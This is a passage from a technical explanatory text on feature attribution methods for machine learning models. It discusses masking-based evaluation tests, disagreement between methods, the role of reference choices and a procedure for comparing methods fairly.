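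Hama and colleagues compared six methods on house prices in Bangalore and on data from particle physics. KernelSHAP scored best overall, but Integrated Gradients was nearly as good and much faster. All but two of the house features were binary, so Integrated Gradients had to evaluate the model at impossible values such as half a swimming pool. KernelSHAP's lead may partly reflect how closely its calculation resembles the test.

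### Do the tests agree with one another?

If different masking values led to the same ranking of methods, their influence would matter less in practice. The largest comparison from 2022 appears reassuring on this point. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, scored 14 attribution methods on eight image datasets, with 256 correctly classified images from each. They masked pixels with the dataset mean, a blur or random noise, and calculated how well the scores correlated. On ImageNet, the results for tests that start with the highest-ranked pixels were:

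| Test | Mean and blur | Mean and random noise | Blur and random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Insertion | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Gevaert and colleagues conclude that the masking variants of a test are largely redundant, and recommend choosing one that suits the data. But they calculated these correlations across images and averaged them over methods, so a high correlation means that the same images score high under both masking values, not that the same method scores best.

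Suppose method A has deletion scores of 2, 4 and 6 on three images when the test masks with the mean, and 3, 5 and 7 when it blurs. Method B has 3, 5 and 7 with the mean, and 2, 4 and 6 with the blur. For each method, the correlation between the scores from the two kinds of masking is 1, but A has the lower (better) scores with the mean and B has them with the blur. This could easily happen with real images, because the scores are averages of the network's raw outputs, and an image with a high output before masking will tend to score high however the test masks it.

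Their masking values were also fairly similar. They had standardised the pixels, so random noise between 0 and 1 lay between the average and one standard deviation above it. They masked at most 15% of the pixels in the deletion test to keep the images from becoming too unnatural.

Agreement between different kinds of test was mostly low, from which Gevaert and colleagues infer that the tests measure different properties. Most tests also ranked the methods inconsistently from image to image. One of the other tests, Sensitivity-n, from Ancona and colleagues' 2017 paper, uses the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. It removes random groups of pixels and measures how closely the sum of their attributions tracks the change in output.

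The comparison of DeepSHAP with DeepLIFT is in effect a comparison of references, because both used the Rescale rule but DeepSHAP averaged over several reference images. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of images by most measures. On CIFAR-10 the difference was much smaller, and on MNIST DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every measure. Judging by these results, averaging over several references isn't always worth the extra computation.

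Picard and colleagues tested whether the masking value changes the ranking of methods. They generated 14,000 explanations for a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet and scored them with 11 ways of masking. The deletion rankings changed greatly from one masking value to another. The same happened with a vision transformer, which has a different architecture.

The insertion rankings were more stable on ResNet-50, but that probably doesn't make them more reliable. An insertion test begins with a fully masked image, unlike anything in the training data. Picard and colleagues found that, on average, 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images closer to it. The insertion test may therefore mostly reward methods that quickly restore a recognisable picture.

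To get around the problem, some researchers retrain the model on masked data, so that masked inputs are no longer unfamiliar. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that this can fail when two features are highly correlated. If the original model uses only the first, a correct explanation will rank that feature highest. But when it is masked, a retrained model can switch to the second and stay accurate, which makes the explanation look wrong. Gevaert and colleagues add that a retrained model can infer the class from the outline of the masked region.

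Rong, Leemann and colleagues also addressed the conflicting rankings that different tests produce in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). They compared twelve versions of the test, with or without retraining, using two removal orders and three ways to fill in the missing pixels. Two of the three used the rest of the image, one through a noisy linear estimate and the other through a generative network. They preferred the linear estimate because it was more stable.

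Realistic fillings also have a weakness, because they can make a correct explanation appear to fail. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct explanation ranks the snow highest, but if a generative model replaces the removed snow with more snow, the classifier's output hardly falls.

Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score and found that this made the rankings more stable. When Picard and colleagues tried this with 12 attribution methods and 10 masking values, the rankings still depended on the masking value. They attribute the difference in results to the earlier study's masking values, which removed less information.

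The standard masking values that removed more information also moved images further from the network's training data. The network often classified even fully masked images with high confidence, so the masking values weren't neutral inputs.

Picard and colleagues therefore generate a masking image for each network by searching for one that brings the inputs to the network's last layer as close to zero as possible. This gave a better compromise between removing information and keeping the images familiar. But the masking image differs between networks, and it is still a reference. In a linear model, a test that masks with it would favour attributions measured against that same image.

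## Comparing explanations across methods

Data scientists often run several attribution methods on one prediction and then have to decide what to do when the results differ. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 people who use these methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the results disagree.

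### How often methods disagree

The interviewees mostly looked at the highest-ranked features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the sizes of attributions from different methods can't be compared directly. Krishna and colleagues therefore defined six measures of agreement that ignore size. The table applies them to two made-up explanations of a loan decision. The first gives wages +5, savings −4, age +3 and housing +1. The second gives wages +5, age +4, savings +3 and housing +1.

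| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features that both explanations include | 3 of the top 3 |
| Rank agreement | Top features in the same position | 1 of 3 |
| Sign agreement | Top features with the same sign | 2 of 3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Top features with the same position and sign | 1 of 3 |
| Rank correlation | How closely the full rankings match | 0.8 |
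| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 5 of 6 |

The study compared KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients, LIME, plain gradients, gradient times input, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input. It didn't test DeepLIFT or DeepSHAP. The data were news sentences, photographs, a set of 1,000 German loan applicants, and COMPAS.

For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. On the news sentences, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both worked on large segments of the image, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which worked on single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Sarpong and Commey say the study found a median correlation below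 0.5, but Krishna and colleagues don't give that figure in their text.

The paper doesn't state a reference for KernelSHAP or Integrated Gradients, so a reader can't tell whether the two methods used the same one. In the tabular results, Integrated Gradients consistently agreed with gradient times input, which implicitly uses a reference of zero, and both disagreed with plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which use no reference. One would expect this pattern if Integrated Gradients also used zero.

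The logistic regression models could have provided a cleaner test because their logits are linear. KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients give identical attributions for a linear logit if they share a reference. On COMPAS, the researchers ran KernelSHAP with all 128 masks and Integrated Gradients with 1,500 steps, which should make calculation errors tiny. Any gap between the two methods on that model would therefore come from using different references or explaining different outputs.

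Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 researchers and practitioners to choose between pairs of explanations. Participants picked KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7.0%. Their most common reasons were that one method had better theory or a newer paper (33%), that one explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). One participant more usefully said that the choice depended on whether they wanted to compare the case with a baseline individual or to understand the model's behaviour close to the input.

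*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to train a model that lets developers control how much its explanations disagree. Training can't remove the effect of using different references, though, because changing the reference changes the attributions even for a linear model.

Since then, Koenen and Wright have attributed disagreement between methods mainly to different references, while Herbinger and colleagues have emphasised interactions and dependence between features.

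### A benchmark with unmatched references

In *IG²*, Zhuo and Ge (2024) proposed a version of Integrated Gradients that builds its own reference. It alters the input step by step until the network's internal representation of it resembles that of an example from another class. They compared it with six other methods, including three of the four discussed here.

Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP used a black image as the reference. DeepSHAP and Expected IG, which averages Integrated Gradients over a sample, used examples from other classes. For the dataset of wafer maps, which show where a silicon wafer has defects, these examples were wafers with no failure pattern.

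The table rearranges some of their results by reference. The score measures how well the attributions pick out the region that people marked as the defect or the object. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Wafer maps, black image | Wafer maps, normal wafers | ImageNet, black image | ImageNet, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.732 | 0.850 | 0.536 | 0.666 |
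| DeepSHAP | Not tested | 0.863 | Not tested | 0.694 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.683 | Not tested | 0.747 | Not tested |

On wafer maps, DeepSHAP scored 0.18 higher than KernelSHAP. The reference changed too, so we can't attribute the difference to the method alone. KernelSHAP also used groups of pixels because there were too many single pixels to sample. Zhuo and Ge think this grouping raised KernelSHAP's score on ImageNet, where it beat DeepSHAP.

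In these comparisons, changing the reference raised the score more than changing the method did. Replacing the black image with examples from other classes raised the score of Integrated Gradients by 0.118 on wafer maps and 0.130 on ImageNet (first row). Switching from Integrated Gradients to DeepSHAP with the same kind of reference raised it by only 0.013 and 0.028.

Other results from the benchmark are less clear. On photographs of faces, replacing the black reference image changed Integrated Gradients' score only from 0.705 to 0.698. In a deletion test on ImageNet, where lower is better, Expected IG scored 0.116 and DeepSHAP 0.206, although both used references drawn from the same distribution. The difference could come from the methods or from the particular images used as references.

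Zhuo and Ge also tested three references with two paths on the wafer maps. With a straight path, their own reference scored 0.845, a sample of training data 0.810 and a black image 0.732. With a path that avoids steep gradients, the same references scored 0.781, 0.804 and 0.758. The best reference for one method may therefore not be the best for another.

Unmatched comparisons have continued, as in the 2026 EEG study described earlier.

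### Separating the causes

Two explanations of one prediction can differ for four reasons: the methods use different references, they divide the total among the features by different rules, at least one has calculation errors, or they explain different outputs.

The choice of output is easy to overlook. Sarpong and Commey define the output of a multiclass model as a logit. Data scientists interviewed by Krishna and colleagues described SHAP values as adding up to the predicted probability. That description leaves out the mean output over the background, and the output can also be a logit.

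With a background sample, the choice between explaining the logit and explaining the probability can change the ranking of the features, even for a logistic regression. Suppose an applicant has a logit of 4, or a 98.2% probability of approval, and the background has three people. The first differs from the applicant only in wages and has a logit of −8, or a probability of about 0.03%. The other two differ only in savings, and each has a logit of −1, or 26.9%.

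Only one feature differs in each comparison, so completeness forces all four methods to give that feature the whole difference. The averages are:

| Output explained | Wages | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 12/3 = 4.00 | (5 + 5)/3 = 3.33 |
| Probability | 0.982/3 = 0.33 | (0.713 + 0.713)/3 = 0.48 |

Wages rank first for the logit, but savings rank first for the probability. A researcher who explained the logit with one method and the probability with another could easily mistake this difference for a disagreement between the methods.

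The following procedure separates the causes:

1. Use the same model, output and features for every method. If KernelSHAP has to group pixels, add up the other methods' attributions within the same groups.
2. Run all four methods with the same single reference. For KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP, this means a background of one case. In Captum, pass DeepSHAP two copies of the case.
3. Run all four methods with the same background sample, averaging DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients over it. Use exactly the same cases each time.
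4. Check completeness for both sets of results. The attributions should sum to the same total for every method.
5. Repeat the random parts with new seeds, including KernelSHAP's masks and the draw of the background sample. Integrated Gradients has no random part once the references are fixed, so increase its number of steps instead.
6. Compare the rankings, using measures like those of Krishna and colleagues.

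The second step also checks the software. When DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule use the same single reference, they should give the same attributions on network types that both support. If they don't, the cause is probably the software or its settings.

If the methods' totals differ in step 4, their outputs or references may not match. A total of 12 for one method and 0.98 for another suggests that one explains a logit and the other a probability. If the outputs and references match, Integrated Gradients may need more steps, or the network may contain an operation that DeepLIFT doesn't handle. KernelSHAP always passes this check, so only repeated runs will reveal its sampling error.

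*The Explanation Game* gives a formula for how much an average attribution depends on the references drawn. If the attributions from $N$ separate references have a mean of $\bar\phi$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar\phi \pm \frac{1.96\,s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

In its example, a model predicts hourly bicycle rentals. With 100 references, the interval ran from −36 to 15 for the hour of the day and from −1 to 12 for whether it was a working day. These intervals were too wide to rank the two features reliably. With the full test set as references, they narrowed to 0.0 to 5.1 for the hour and 0.6 to 2.0 for the working day.

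The same formula works for the gap between two methods if the user calculates the gap for each reference. This is usually more precise than comparing two intervals, because a reference that gives wages a high attribution under one method often does so under the other.

If the methods still differ after all these steps by more than the variation between seeds, the difference comes from their rules for dividing the total. Its size can still depend on the reference. In the two-layer ReLU network from earlier, the methods agreed under one shared reference and disagreed under another, so step 3 is still necessary even when the methods agree in step 2.

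The procedure requires a lot of computation for KernelSHAP. With 20 features, 2,088 masks and 100 background cases, one explanation takes about 209,000 model calls, compared with 10,000 gradient calls for Integrated Gradients with 100 steps per background case. Researchers may have to run the procedure on a small random sample of inputs.

### When the references should differ

Using the same reference is right for comparing methods, but two people with different questions may need different references. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets Shapley values that use a data average as the reference as answers to "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" It points out that there may be no case with that average output. In the earlier example with ten past applicants, the mean score was 45, but every applicant scored 0, 50 or 100.

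*The Explanation Game* compares the input with real cases chosen to suit the question. If software gives an essay a B+, for example, the student probably wants to know how their essay differs from those that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than from all essays.

The paper demonstrates this with a model of loan defaults and data from Lending Club, an online lender. The model gave one high-income applicant a risk score of 0.28, too high for approval. The table shows the attributions under two backgrounds.

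| Feature | Compared with all applications | Compared with accepted applications |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Mean score of the background | 0.14 | 0.05 |

An analyst who asks why this application is riskier than a typical one needs the first column. The applicant needs the second, which shows how the application differs from the ones the lender accepted. With only the first column, the applicant would conclude that debt, credit score and income had nothing to do with the refusal.

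Suppose one team explained this refusal using KernelSHAP with all applications as the background, and another used Integrated Gradients with accepted applications. Rerunning both methods with all applications would make them comparable, but the results would not answer the applicant's question. It would be better to run both methods with each background and report the results for each background separately.

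Two explanations that give a feature opposite signs may not contradict each other. One of Krishna and colleagues' interviewees described two explanations of a loan refusal. A bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one and against it in the other, which the interviewee called a clear disagreement. Both could be right if the applicant had one bankruptcy and the first explanation compared the applicant with people who had none, while the second used people who had several.

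A single average over references can also combine answers to several questions. *The Explanation Game* explains why a model gave a well-educated person a low probability of earning more than $50,000 a year. Education's average attribution over all the data was only −0.01. When the researchers grouped the references by the attributions they produced, education's attribution was −0.47 in a group with 2.1% of the references and +0.08 in one with 28.0%. Reporting the groups separately preserves these differences.

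### What the impossibility result means

People often use attributions to decide what to change. If wages have a positive attribution, an applicant may assume that earning more would raise the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can be no better than guessing, whatever reference the method uses.

Their theorem applies to methods that are complete and "linear". A method is linear here if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each feature, it gives each feature the attribution it would give if that feature's function were the whole model. Exact SHAP values and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

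Two models with one feature show the problem. A lender scores applicants by their number of credit cards, $x$:

$$f_A(x) = 2x, \qquad f_B(x) = 3x - 5\max(0,\, x - 4)$$

Both models give 0 points for no cards and 10 points for five. With a reference of no cards, completeness therefore gives the applicant's five cards an attribution of +10 under either model. But a sixth card would raise the score to 12 under model A and lower it to 8 under model B. The applicant needs to know this effect, which the attribution doesn't measure because it depends on how the score changes between the reference and the input.

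Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any input, any feature and any two kinds of behaviour near the input, provided that the type of model is flexible enough, as ReLU networks of reasonable size are, and that some of the reference values lie outside the range of changes being considered. If a user tries to tell the two behaviours apart from the attributions alone, the guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two cases add up to at most 100%, no better than a coin flip.

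DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule isn't linear in this sense. In an earlier example, it gave −0.5 to a feature that had no effect on the output. The theorem therefore doesn't cover it directly, but DeepLIFT also gives +10 for both credit card models, so it has the same weakness.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't prove that attributions will mislead users about a typical trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used the attributions to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to small changes in the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. For Integrated Gradients, a reference with every feature at its minimum generally did better than one with every feature at zero, but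 both were often near chance.

Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, probably because these tasks concern small changes near the input. Every method was close to chance on images.

The attributions can be correct even where the theorem applies. Under both models, the +10 correctly describes the difference between five cards and none. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where comparing the attribution with the feature's difference from the reference gives the sign of the weight. There are also other ways to answer the question. For example, an applicant who wants to know the effect of a sixth card can ask the lender to run the model with six.

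Bilodeau and colleagues prove that attributions from complete and linear methods can fail to reveal how a model behaves near an input. This would be true even if all such methods agreed, so matching the references makes methods comparable but doesn't make their attributions a guide to what the applicant should change. Sarpong and Commey attribute a different claim to the paper, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which makes disagreement unavoidable.

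### Checking a published explanation

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions. It asks researchers to state the choices that define their attributions, which the survey groups into five types. The last column of the table shows how these types apply to the four methods.

| Choice | Question it answers | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
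| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | For KernelSHAP, whether absent values come from marginal or conditional filling |
| Reference | What is the input compared with? | The single reference, or the cases in the background sample |
| Path | What route does the method follow? | For Integrated Gradients, usually a straight line |
| Perturbation distribution | Which inputs count as nearby? | Mainly relevant to LIME and similar methods |
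| Conservation rule | What does the method pass back through the network? | For DeepLIFT, the Rescale or RevealCancel rule |

The survey lists four common types of reference, and readers need different details about each. For a fixed reference such as zero, they need to know what zero means after any scaling of the data. For a mean, they need to know which dataset the researchers averaged. For a background sample, they need the population, the selection method and the number of cases. For a reference built to suit the data, such as a blurred image or a paraphrased sentence, they need the procedure and its settings.

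For these four methods, readers also need to know which model output was explained and how many masks or steps were used. Bilodeau and colleagues report most of this for their tabular experiments. They used KernelSHAP with 100 background cases and 500 masks, and Integrated Gradients with 20 steps and two named references. Readers can therefore tell that the two methods used different references, and that 20 steps is at the low end of the range Integrated Gradients' designers recommended.

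If a study reports the prediction and all the attributions but not the reference, readers can still calculate the output at the reference, or the mean output over the background. By completeness, this equals the prediction minus the sum of the attributions. For the Lending Club applicant, the attributions in the second column add up to 0.22, which gives a mean output of 0.28 − 0.22 = 0.06. This matches the reported mean of 0.05, allowing for rounding.

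A result below 0 or above 1 means that the attributions can't be complete explanations of a probability, so the study may have explained a logit. If two studies of the same prediction and output give clearly different results, they probably used different references. Matching results don't prove that the studies used the same reference, because many inputs can produce the same output. To find out which reference a study used, the reader may have to check its code or ask the researchers.
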